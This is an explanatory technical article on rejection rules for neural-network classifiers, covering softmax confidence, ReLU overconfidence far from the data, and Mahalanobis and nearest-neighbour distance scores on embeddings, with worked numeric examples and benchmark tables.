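# Rejecting Spurious Neural-Network Classifications with Rules on Feature Embeddings

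## What a spurious classification is and why confidence misses it

A neural-network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its designers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat", "dog" or "truck", and it then assigns one of those labels to every input. The list has no entry for "none of these". *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) treats this limitation as part of the definition of a classifier, so better training does not remove it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a network may label a crab "clapping" with high confidence, although none of the network's training images have anything to do with crabs.

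A classification is spurious when the network returns a class but the input belongs to another class or to none on the list. Where a wrong label can do harm, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, engineers may prefer no answer to a wrong one. They can then add a rejection rule, a test that either accepts a prediction or withholds it, and send the withheld cases to a doctor or a second sensor. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) traces the literature on this idea to the 1960s, before deep learning. One family of rules uses the network's internal representation of an input, called its embedding, and withholds the prediction when the embedding is unlike those of correctly classified inputs. Any such rule also withholds some correct predictions, so its value depends on how many of these are lost for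 each wrong prediction removed.

### One input on its way through a network

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trains an ordinary image classifier. Its input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. The last inner layer outputs 512 numbers. This vector is the embedding, written h, which many papers call the penultimate feature vector. Henzinger and colleagues assume that layers this close to the output hold similar values for inputs of the same class and different values for inputs of different classes.

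The final step turns h into class scores, also known as logits, one for each of the ten classes. The score of class k is

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where wₖ is a vector of 512 weights that belongs to class k, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and bₖ is a constant. Stacked as rows, the ten weight vectors form a matrix W, and the whole step reads z = Wh + b. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

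pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax confidence is the largest of these numbers. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the fraction, so confidence depends only on the differences between scores.

In a toy network with two classes and three embedding values, the weights for "cat" are (1, 0, 0), those for "dog" are (0, 1, 0), and both constants are zero. An image whose embedding is (2, 1, 0) scores 2 for cat and 1 for dog, so the network labels it "cat" with a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

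### Two ways to get a wrong label

The crab is an unknown input because no label on the list is right for it. A network can also mislabel an input whose class is on the list. Gogulapati's network mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test images, including 67 dogs labelled "cat" and 66 cats labelled "dog". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated detecting these two kinds of error as separate problems, and the field has kept the division. Misclassification detection, or failure prediction, means finding wrong predictions on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means finding inputs from outside that distribution.

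Being out of distribution (OOD) is different from being misclassified, though. A pencil drawing of a dog is OOD for a network trained only on photographs, but the network may still label it "dog". An OOD benchmark counts rejecting that label as a success, even though the user loses a correct prediction. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments in which very good OOD results gave a false impression of safety, and comparing rules on OOD inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

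A spurious classification is also easy to confuse with a spurious correlation, which is a cue that accompanies a class in the training data without being part of it, such as sand behind camels. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which a square was deliberately added to the top left corner of every fox image and the top right corner of every cat image. Accidental cues are harder to find. *SpurLens* (2025) has a language model propose objects that often appear with a class, then filters them with four questions. It keeps an object only if the object can exist without the class, is not part of it, and neither the object nor the class nearly always comes with the other.

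A network that relies on the square gives the right label as long as the square is on the left in fox images, so a spurious correlation can lie behind thousands of correct classifications. It produces a spurious classification when the square is on the right in a fox image. A network may also mislabel a blurred dog as "cat" without relying on any such cue. A rejection rule has to catch the wrong label whether or not a spurious correlation caused it.

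### Counting gains and losses

A rejection rule computes a score for each prediction and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Hasan and colleagues, the rule accepts when the confidence score κ(x) of an input x is at least τ and otherwise refuses to predict; how to choose τ is a question of its own. Two ratios describe the result:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

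Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 80 are wrong, and a rule rejects 100 of the 1,000, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 | 50 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Accepted | 30 (missed errors) | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 90%. Of the 900 accepted predictions, 30 are wrong, so selective risk is 3.3%, compared with an error rate of 8% without the rule. The rule also rejects 50 correct predictions, one for each error it removes. A rule that rejected 100 predictions at random would on average remove 8 wrong predictions and 92 correct ones, leaving the error rate among the rest at 8%. A rule that rejects everything leaves no errors but also no answers. Gogulapati treats selective risk as undefined in that case, so that such a rule does not get a perfect score of zero.

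As an error detector, the rule has a precision of 50% (half of its rejections were justified) and a recall of 62.5% (it caught 50 of the 80 errors). Both change with the threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random input that should be rejected above a random input that should be accepted. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

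AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, so it can make a rule look better than it is. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, on a network that misclassified 1.7% of handwritten digits, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, was only 48%. When errors are that rare, a rule that rejects even a small fraction of the correct predictions can reject more correct predictions than errors.

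For unknown inputs, papers often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. Lower is better, and a score unrelated to whether an input is in-distribution gives an FPR95 of 95%.

### The softmax baseline

The rejection rule that needs the least computation uses only the softmax confidence, which the classifier already computes. It accepts the prediction if the confidence is high and withholds it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this rule as a baseline for later methods. They tested how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones in trained networks for images, text and speech. The AUROC was 93% on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Confidence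 also separated most unknown images from known ones, with an AUROC of 95% when the CIFAR-10 network was given photographs of scenes.

The same experiments showed that confidence is misleading when read as the probability that a prediction is right. The digit network's average confidence was 86% for its wrong predictions, 91% for random noise, and 92% for printed characters, which were not in its training data. Ranking inputs by confidence still worked fairly well because genuine digits tended to receive even higher values.

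After ten years, the baseline is still hard to beat on known inputs. In Gogulapati's counts from a single training run on CIFAR-10, rejecting the 1,000 least confident of 10,000 predictions removes 425 of the 708 errors, along with 575 correct predictions. This lowers the error rate from 7.1% to 3.1%, close to the result in the invented example above. Further rejections bring smaller improvements.

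| Rejections, least confident first | Errors removed | Correct predictions lost | Correct lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 425 | 575 | 1.4 |
| Next 1,000 | 185 | 815 | 4.4 |
| Next 1,000 | 55 | 945 | 17 |
| Next 2,000 | 35 | 1,965 | 56 |

Eight errors remain among the 5,000 most confident predictions. Lowering coverage further to remove them would mean rejecting hundreds of correct predictions for each error. The network was also overconfident, averaging 98% confidence on a set of images where its accuracy was 92%.

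Confidence is less reliable on unknown inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 95% on the CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on the house numbers. Despite this gap, the two sets of values overlap heavily. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers, which the network labels as "cat", "truck" or another CIFAR-10 class.

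### How confidence can be high for the wrong input

The softmax formula is partly why confidence misses spurious classifications. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the winning score minus the other. In the toy network, d was 1 and confidence was 73%. Multiplying the embedding by 5, to (10, 5, 0), raises the scores to 10 and 5, so d becomes 5 and confidence rises to 99.3%. The embedding still points in the same direction and resembles a cat no more than it did before. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that because the exponential grows so fast, small additions to the scores can change the probabilities substantially.

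Softmax compares the classes with one another but does not measure whether any of them fits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about this from the research literature. In one, van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that the softmax output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, which here means ambiguity between the known classes. This fits the results above rather well. An image halfway between cat and dog gets two similar scores and a low confidence, so the baseline catches many misread inputs, but an image of something else may still score much higher for one class than for the others.

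It is less settled why a network gives some unknown inputs a high top score. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) offers a simple model in which an unknown input shares local features with one randomly chosen known class but lacks the global features that connect this class with related ones. For example, a patch of fur-like texture could raise the score for "cat" without the rest of the animal. The model is an assumption that makes the mathematics tractable, and real unknown inputs need not all follow it, but it explains how an input can score highly for a class it otherwise doesn't resemble.

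#### Movement that the scores do not register

Confidence also has a blind spot that follows from linear algebra. Return to the toy embedding (2, 1, 0) and change its third value from 0 to 1,000. Both classes have a weight of zero there, so the scores stay at 2 and 1 and the confidence at 73%, although the embedding has moved to a place where no training image may ever have put it. In general, if a vector v is orthogonal to every class weight vector, then Wv = 0, and for any number λ

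W(h + λv) + b = Wh + λWv + b = Wh + b.

The set of all such v is the null space of W. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, observe that the same holds at any layer whose weight matrix has a null space, and so for images too. They added strong noise of this kind to an image. A person would discard the result as corrupted, but the network's output is the same as for the clean original.

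Gogulapati's network maps 512 embedding values to 10 scores, so the embedding can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score. Softmax ignores an equal change in all scores, which raises the number of directions that don't affect confidence to at least 503.

A network with more classes than embedding values may have no null space. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) discusses a vision transformer with 768 embedding values and 1,000 classes, whose scores can in principle preserve everything in h. Confidence still reduces those scores to one number. At any given embedding, this number changes fastest in a single direction, and a small step in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves confidence unchanged to first order. Unlike the null-space result, this does not guarantee that confidence stays the same when h moves further, because the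 direction of fastest change differs from input to input.

#### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result about inputs far from the training set. It applies to networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling and a linear last step. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes its scores within region l as f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where the matrix Vˡ has one row per class.

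The theorem requires that Vˡ have no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network assigns class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at the scaled input αx. As α grows without limit, that probability tends to 1. The condition is mild, because two identical rows would mean that the scores of two classes change in exactly the same way whenever the input changes within a region, which hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

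The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. In that region, the score of class k at αx is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of the region's matrix, so each score is linear in α. When the rows are distinct, one class's score has the largest slope for all but a negligible set of directions. Its lead over every other class then grows linearly with α, and its softmax confidence approaches 1.

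Adjusting the output therefore cannot fix the problem. A common correction divides all scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, but a larger α offsets it. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different type of network, whose scores are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, so the softmax formula alone does not cause the problem.

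How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested the construction on images of random noise, looking for the smallest scaling factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28 for their four ordinarily trained networks. When they clipped the scaled noise to the permitted range of pixel values, over 98% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. Noise is an artificial input, but the result shows that the effect can occur even when inputs are bounded.

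A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only ReLU networks, a restriction that *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists among the points others often overstate. Many current networks contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps the expected outputs bounded however distant the input is. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, whereas classifiers normally use a different training loss. Even a bound on the scores must be very tight to limit confidence usefully, because with two classes a lead of 5 in score already gives 99.3% confidence.

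One can also train a network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way using noise images, and its FPR95 on house numbers fell from 78% to 12%. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, it fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) finds a similar weakness in training on stand-ins for unknown inputs more generally, because designers choose the stand-ins by rules of thumb that do not target the regions where overconfidence is most likely.

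### What the embedding still holds

Rules that use the embedding h assume that it keeps information the class scores discard. Each class's score depends only on how far h extends along that class's weight vector. *CORE* (2026) therefore splits h into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector, which carries confidence, and a perpendicular part, which carries evidence of whether the input belongs to the known data. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measures the discarded part by computing how widely a class's embeddings scatter within the null space of W, where variation doesn't change any score.

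Wang and colleagues provide evidence that such variation can be useful for rejection. Using a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they took pictures of textures as unknown inputs and ranked all images only by the angle between the embedding and the space that the class weights span. The AUROC was 95.5%, higher than for any of the methods they compared that used scores or probabilities. Measures of this kind did less well on photographs of plants and animals, where a detector must tell apart finely divided classes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the missing class information, and their own method combines such a measure with that information.

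The case is weaker for misread inputs. Gogulapati added a simple embedding distance to confidence and found that it ranked errors worse than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 88% against 92%. Shin and Kim compared 19 existing detectors under changes such as blur, artistic renderings and unusually hard photographs. On the vision transformer, softmax confidence averaged an AUROC of 85%, while two well-known distances, one to class centres and one to nearest neighbours, scored 42% and 49%, no better than chance. They attribute this to ordinary distances mostly measuring how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects. They improved on confidence only by removing the main directions of variation from h, measuring how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class, and adding the result to confidence. This raised the AUROC by less than a tenth of a percentage point on the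 transformer, and by nearly one point on a network whose confidence predicted errors less well.

The embedding can also lose information. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites work by Pearce and colleagues in which overlap between known and unknown inputs in the final layer mattered more than runaway softmax values. No rule on h can separate the crab from a pair of clapping hands if the network maps both to the same h. If it maps them to different points that have similar scores, a rule that measures position in the embedding space may still separate them.

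## Rejecting by distance from a class centre

One way to measure position in the embedding space is to compare an embedding with the average embedding of a class. The procedure works on a network that is already trained:

1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record their embeddings.
2. Average the embeddings of each class k. The result is the class centre, μₖ.
3. Compute the embedding h of a new input and its distance to the centres.
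4. Accept the prediction if the distance is no larger than a threshold, and withhold it otherwise.

Step 3 does not specify whether to use the centre of the predicted class or the nearest centre of any class, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose that in the toy network, whose scores for cat and dog are the first and second embedding values, the cat centre is (6, 1, 0) and the dog centre is (2, 3, 0). An image with embedding (3, 2.5, 0) scores 3 for cat and 2.5 for dog, so the network labels it "cat". It lies 3.4 from the cat centre but only 1.1 from the dog centre. With a threshold of 2, the predicted-class rule rejects the label. The nearest-centre rule tests only whether the image resembles some known class, so the image's closeness to the dog centre is enough for it to accept the label "cat".

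Changes to an embedding that leave confidence unchanged still affect both rules. If the third embedding value rises to 1,000, the distance to either centre rises to about 1,000.

### Measuring distance in units of spread

The distances above are Euclidean, meaning ordinary straight-line distances. They treat a step of a given size alike in every direction, although the embeddings of a class usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It follows from the assumption that the embeddings of class k form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around μₖ, with the density

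p(h | k) = (2π)^(−d/2) · det(S)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ))

Here d is the number of embedding values, and h − μₖ is the displacement from the centre, written as a column of numbers. The superscript ᵀ turns the column into a row. S, which most papers write as Σ, is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each embedding value, and its other entries record how pairs of values vary together. S⁻¹ is its inverse, and det(S), its determinant, measures the overall size of the cloud. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives

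−2 log p(h | k) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ) + log det(S) + d log 2π

The first term on the right is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If all classes share S, the other two terms are the same for every class and every input, so ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by density. If each class has its own covariance matrix, the determinants differ, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a rule must then use the full expression.

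To estimate the shared matrix from N training examples, one subtracts from each embedding hᵢ the centre of its own class, μ₍ᵢ₎, and averages the products:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)(hᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎)ᵀ

For example, a class might have centre (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between the two values. Its standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance divides each displacement from the centre by the matching standard deviation.

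| Embedding | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(3²/4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(1.5²/0.25) = 3 |

The two measures rank the points in opposite orders. With a threshold of 2, the Euclidean rule rejects only the first point and the Mahalanobis rule rejects only the second. The second point is closer to the centre, but it lies in a direction in which the class hardly varies. Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the threshold but not the ranking.

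If the embedding values are correlated, whitening rotates the axes to uncorrelated directions (the eigenvectors of S) and divides by the standard deviation along each. The Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening. Directions with little variance therefore get the most weight, even if the variation along them is only noise, so *ReMaD* (2026) keeps only the directions with the largest variances. But dropping the others can make detection worse. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) recomputed the distance with only some of the directions and found that one vision transformer detected unknown images best using mainly low-variance directions.

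### The 2018 detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this distance as a way to detect unusual inputs to trained softmax classifiers. They used the nearest centre. Their justification begins by expanding the squared distance:

(h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ) = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μₖᵀS⁻¹h + μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ

Dividing the densities by their sum over all classes turns them into class probabilities. The term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels and leaves exactly the softmax formula, with weights wₖ = S⁻¹μₖ and a constant bₖ that depends on μₖ and on how common the class is. Lee and colleagues concluded that the embeddings of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. Other distributions lead to the same formula, so the argument does not prove that the embeddings are Gaussian. The distance keeps the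 term that softmax cancels, and this term grows when an embedding moves far away from all the classes at once.

As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest centre, which was about as accurate as using softmax. They then tested rejection with a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as unknown inputs. The table compares their distance measure with softmax confidence and with ODIN, an earlier method that refines confidence by rescaling the scores and slightly altering the image.

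| Score | House numbers accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 68% |
| ODIN | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45% |
| with an altered input image | 8% |
| with distances from several layers | 9% |
| with both | 4% |

The distance alone beat confidence but not ODIN, so most of the improvement came from two additions. One shifts every pixel slightly to bring the embedding closer to its nearest centre, and the other combines distances measured at several layers of the network. Lee and colleagues tuned both on 1,000 known images and 1,000 house numbers, which a designer cannot do without knowing what unknown inputs will look like. When they tuned on deliberately distorted CIFAR-10 images instead, the share of accepted house numbers rose from 4% to 24%. Later work mostly measured the distance only at the last layer.

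### Embeddings of unequal length

This simpler version works well on some networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why in *Mahalanobis++*. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 embedding values that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly. With the Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58% on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to contain none of the ImageNet classes, compared with 31% for a less accurate transformer.

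They traced the difference to the length of the embeddings, ‖h‖, the Euclidean distance of h from the origin. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, length hardly varies. For example, if 1,024 independent values have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all lengths lie between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein proved more generally that the squared length stays close to the sum of the variances plus the squared length of the class centre. They then drew artificial embeddings from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, and the lengths matched this prediction. The lengths of the real training embeddings varied far more, both within and between classes.

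Unequal embedding lengths are a particular problem for the shared covariance matrix, which is averaged over all classes and is therefore too wide for classes that vary little and too narrow for classes that vary a lot. On SwinV2-B, short embeddings had small distances and long ones had large distances, whether or not the image belonged to a known class. Müller and Hein showed this by rescaling the embeddings of the unknown images without changing their direction. The rule rejected all of these images when the embeddings were twice their original length, and accepted all of them when the embeddings were halved or shrunk to zero.

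A vector of zeros can pass the distance test. Its squared distance to centre k is μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ, which is below the threshold if the centre is close enough to the origin relative to the shared spread. An image of a single colour can come close to this case, because it often produces weak activations and therefore an embedding with a small norm.

#### Scaling to unit length

The remedy is to divide every embedding h by its length, giving h/‖h‖, before computing the centres and the covariance matrix, and to do the same with each new embedding. This keeps only each embedding's direction. In the toy network, (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) both become (0.89, 0.45, 0), so the stretching that raised softmax confidence no longer affects the distance.

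Points on a sphere cannot be exactly Gaussian, but the fit improved. Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones. For SwinV2-B, the average squared relative deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The known test images that the rule wrongly flagged as unknown were also spread over more classes, 728 of the 1,000 instead of 634.

They tested the change on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks, with five sets of unknown images. It lowered the average FPR95 in 41 of the networks. The table shows the overall result, two of the networks that improved, and the three exceptions.

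| Network | FPR95, five sets: original | FPR95, five sets: unit length | FPR95, NINCO: original | FPR95, NINCO: unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| EVA02-L (lowest average) | 19.7% | 17.7% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
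| ViT-L, "augreg" | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

On average, the scaled rule rejects 651 of 1,000 unknown images and the original rule rejects 575. Each also rejects 50 of 1,000 known images, most of which the network would have labelled correctly. Softmax confidence would reject 473 unknown images if it also rejected 50 known ones. Scaling therefore helps substantially, but the scaled rule still accepts about a third of the unknown images. Some of these may not be errors, since most of the five sets contain a few pictures of ImageNet classes. However, the accepted share is higher on NINCO, which contains no such pictures.

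The two "augreg" transformers are named after a training recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation. Their embeddings already had nearly equal lengths and fitted the Gaussian model well, so scaling did not help. Müller and Hein could not explain why the recipe has this effect. A third transformer, fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings, lost this advantage and benefited from scaling. Scaling helped ResNet50 on photographs close to the ImageNet classes but made it worse on more distant images, where its FPR95 rose from 32% to 43%.

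Scaling also helped with artificial images. Müller and Hein ran three networks on 17 types of noise and other simple patterns, and counted a distance as failing on a type if at least 10% of that type's images passed. The original distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 types for the three networks, and the scaled distance failed on none. On smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 53% to 44%, an improvement similar in size to that on ImageNet.

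#### Alternatives to unit length

Unit length is not always the best choice. Janiak and colleagues divided each embedding by ‖h‖ raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives unit length. The best β differed between networks. They chose it using only known images, by measuring how the embeddings spread, and this usually worked better than fixing β at 0 or 1.

Another correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues, subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data. In Müller and Hein's tests, its average FPR95 was 41.8%, hardly better than the original distance, and 38.9% when combined with scaling. *MahaVar* (2026) instead adds the variance of the distances to the class centres, because a known input should be much closer to one centre than to the rest.

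Classes can also differ in spread after scaling. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, trained a network to label every pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy tissue or a known type of lesion. They scaled the embeddings and measured the distance to the predicted class's centre. With a single threshold for all classes, the rule flagged 28.1% of the pixels in known lesions as unknown. With a separate threshold for each class, this fell to 3.6%, but the share of unfamiliar abnormalities that passed as a known lesion rose from 0.7% to 10.5%. Graf and colleagues preferred separate thresholds because known lesions are likely to be more common than unfamiliar ones. The two versions were also set to accept different shares of known pixels, so the use of separate thresholds does not explain the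 whole difference.

### When the centre is a poor guide

#### Classes with several clusters

A single centre describes a class badly if the class's embeddings form separate groups. Suppose half of a class lies around (−5, 0) and the other half around (5, 0). The centre is then (0, 0), where there may be no training examples, and an unknown input that lands there gets a distance of zero. The gap between the groups also adds 25 to the variance along the first axis, so the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences along that axis.

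Classes with more than one cluster may be common. *ProtoSeam* (2026) reports a second cluster in 706 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In one class, hard disks built into computers formed one cluster and portable hard disks another. The test measured how far 150 training images per class lay from the class centre, and looked for two well-separated groups of distances, the smaller with at least 15% of the images. The count is rough, because the test would miss two clusters equally far from the centre, as in the example above, and could count a group of merely untypical images as a cluster. Some rules store several prototypes per class to handle multiple clusters.

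Making the classes more compact during training does not reliably help. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that a training term that pulls embeddings towards their class centre lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%.

#### Too few examples

A covariance matrix for 768 embedding values has about 295,000 distinct entries, and a small training set cannot determine them. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied this problem in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using a language model that sorts chatbot requests by purpose. They trained it on five examples per class, 60 in total, and tried to detect requests that fitted none of the classes.

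With the covariance matrix estimated from the same 60 examples, the AUROC was 85%. Estimating the matrix from about 30,000 examples, with the network unchanged, raised the AUROC to 99%, so the embeddings already contained the necessary information. The AUROC was lower with 60 examples because they can vary in at most 59 independent directions, which leaves the matrix without an inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the other 709 directions a weight of zero, so the rule cannot detect movement along them, much as softmax cannot detect movement in the null space.

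The 30,000 examples were available only for the experiment, so Talur and colleagues also tested a correction called shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance v in every direction:

S′ = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the average of the estimated variances, and α was 0.1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. In the main comparison with five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85% to 94%. The softmax confidence baseline reached 92%, so the distance beat it only with shrinkage. With 1,500 examples from 150 classes, shrinkage made no difference.

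Scarce data is also a practical reason for sharing one covariance matrix among all classes. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, barely more than the 1,024 values in a SwinV2-B embedding, so a separate matrix for each class would be unreliable. Outlying training embeddings can distort even a shared matrix, so *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts it for each new input.

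#### Errors close to a centre

A distance rule accepts any misread input whose embedding lies near a class centre, and many do. Suppose the Gaussian model holds perfectly for a network with 512 embedding values. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an image from its own class centre then averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Suppose also that the cat and dog centres are 7 standard deviations apart, and that an image of a dog lies 4 standard deviations from the dog centre in the direction of the cat centre. It is closer to the cat centre, so the network labels it "cat". Along the line between the centres, it is 3 standard deviations from the cat centre, which adds 9 to the squared distance, where an ordinary cat image would add about 1. The excess of 8 is too small to detect among the normal variation in the other 511 directions. This helps to explain why centre distances did poorly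 on misread inputs in Shin and Kim's comparison and in Gogulapati's tests.

Unknown inputs can lie near a centre too, and more classes make this more likely. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of classes from 3 to 20, the distance from an unknown request to its nearest centre fell by 20%, and with 150 classes it fell by 37%. A nearest-centre rule with a fixed threshold therefore accepts more unknown inputs as the number of classes grows.

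## Rejecting by distance from the nearest training examples

A class centre replaces thousands of training embeddings with a single average. Another option is to keep all the embeddings and measure how far a new input lies from the closest ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the standard version of this rule:

1. Run the training images through the trained network, divide each embedding by its length, and store the results.
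2. Scale the embedding of a new input to unit length in the same way.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th distance in the list, rₖ.
5. Accept the prediction if rₖ is no larger than a threshold, and withhold it otherwise.

The threshold is a quantile of the distances computed for known inputs. For example, to accept 95% of 10,000 known inputs, one sorts their distances to the k-th nearest training example in ascending order and uses the 9,500th. This requires no examples of unknown inputs.

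Suppose we store five training images for the toy network, and the network labels a new image with the embedding (3, 2.5, 0) as "cat".

| Stored embedding | Class | Distance from the new image after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 0) | dog | 0.29 |
| (5, 2, 0) | cat | 0.31 |
| (4, 1, 0) | cat | 0.45 |
| (6, 1, 0) | cat | 0.52 |
| (1, 4, 0) | dog | 0.62 |

The distance is 0.29 with k = 1 and 0.45 with k = 3. The rule does not use class labels, so it does not matter that the nearest image is a dog.

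Scaling matters even more here than for class centres. On one ImageNet network, it lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain that known images tend to have longer embeddings than unknown ones, so without scaling, the embeddings of two known images can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

### What k controls

With k = 1, a single stray training example can make an unknown input look familiar. A larger k requires more training examples nearby, but if k is too large, the k-th neighbour lies outside the local cluster and the rule no longer follows the shape of the data closely.

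Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, where 1,000 is nearly the number of training images in a class. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, uses the average with k set to 20 and 50.

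The rule needs no assumption about the shape of a class because rₖ is a measure of density. A ball of radius rₖ around h contains k of the n stored embeddings. The fraction k/n is therefore roughly the probability of landing in that ball, which is the density p(h) times the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume is c · rₖᵈ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so

p(h) ≈ k / (n · c · rₖᵈ)

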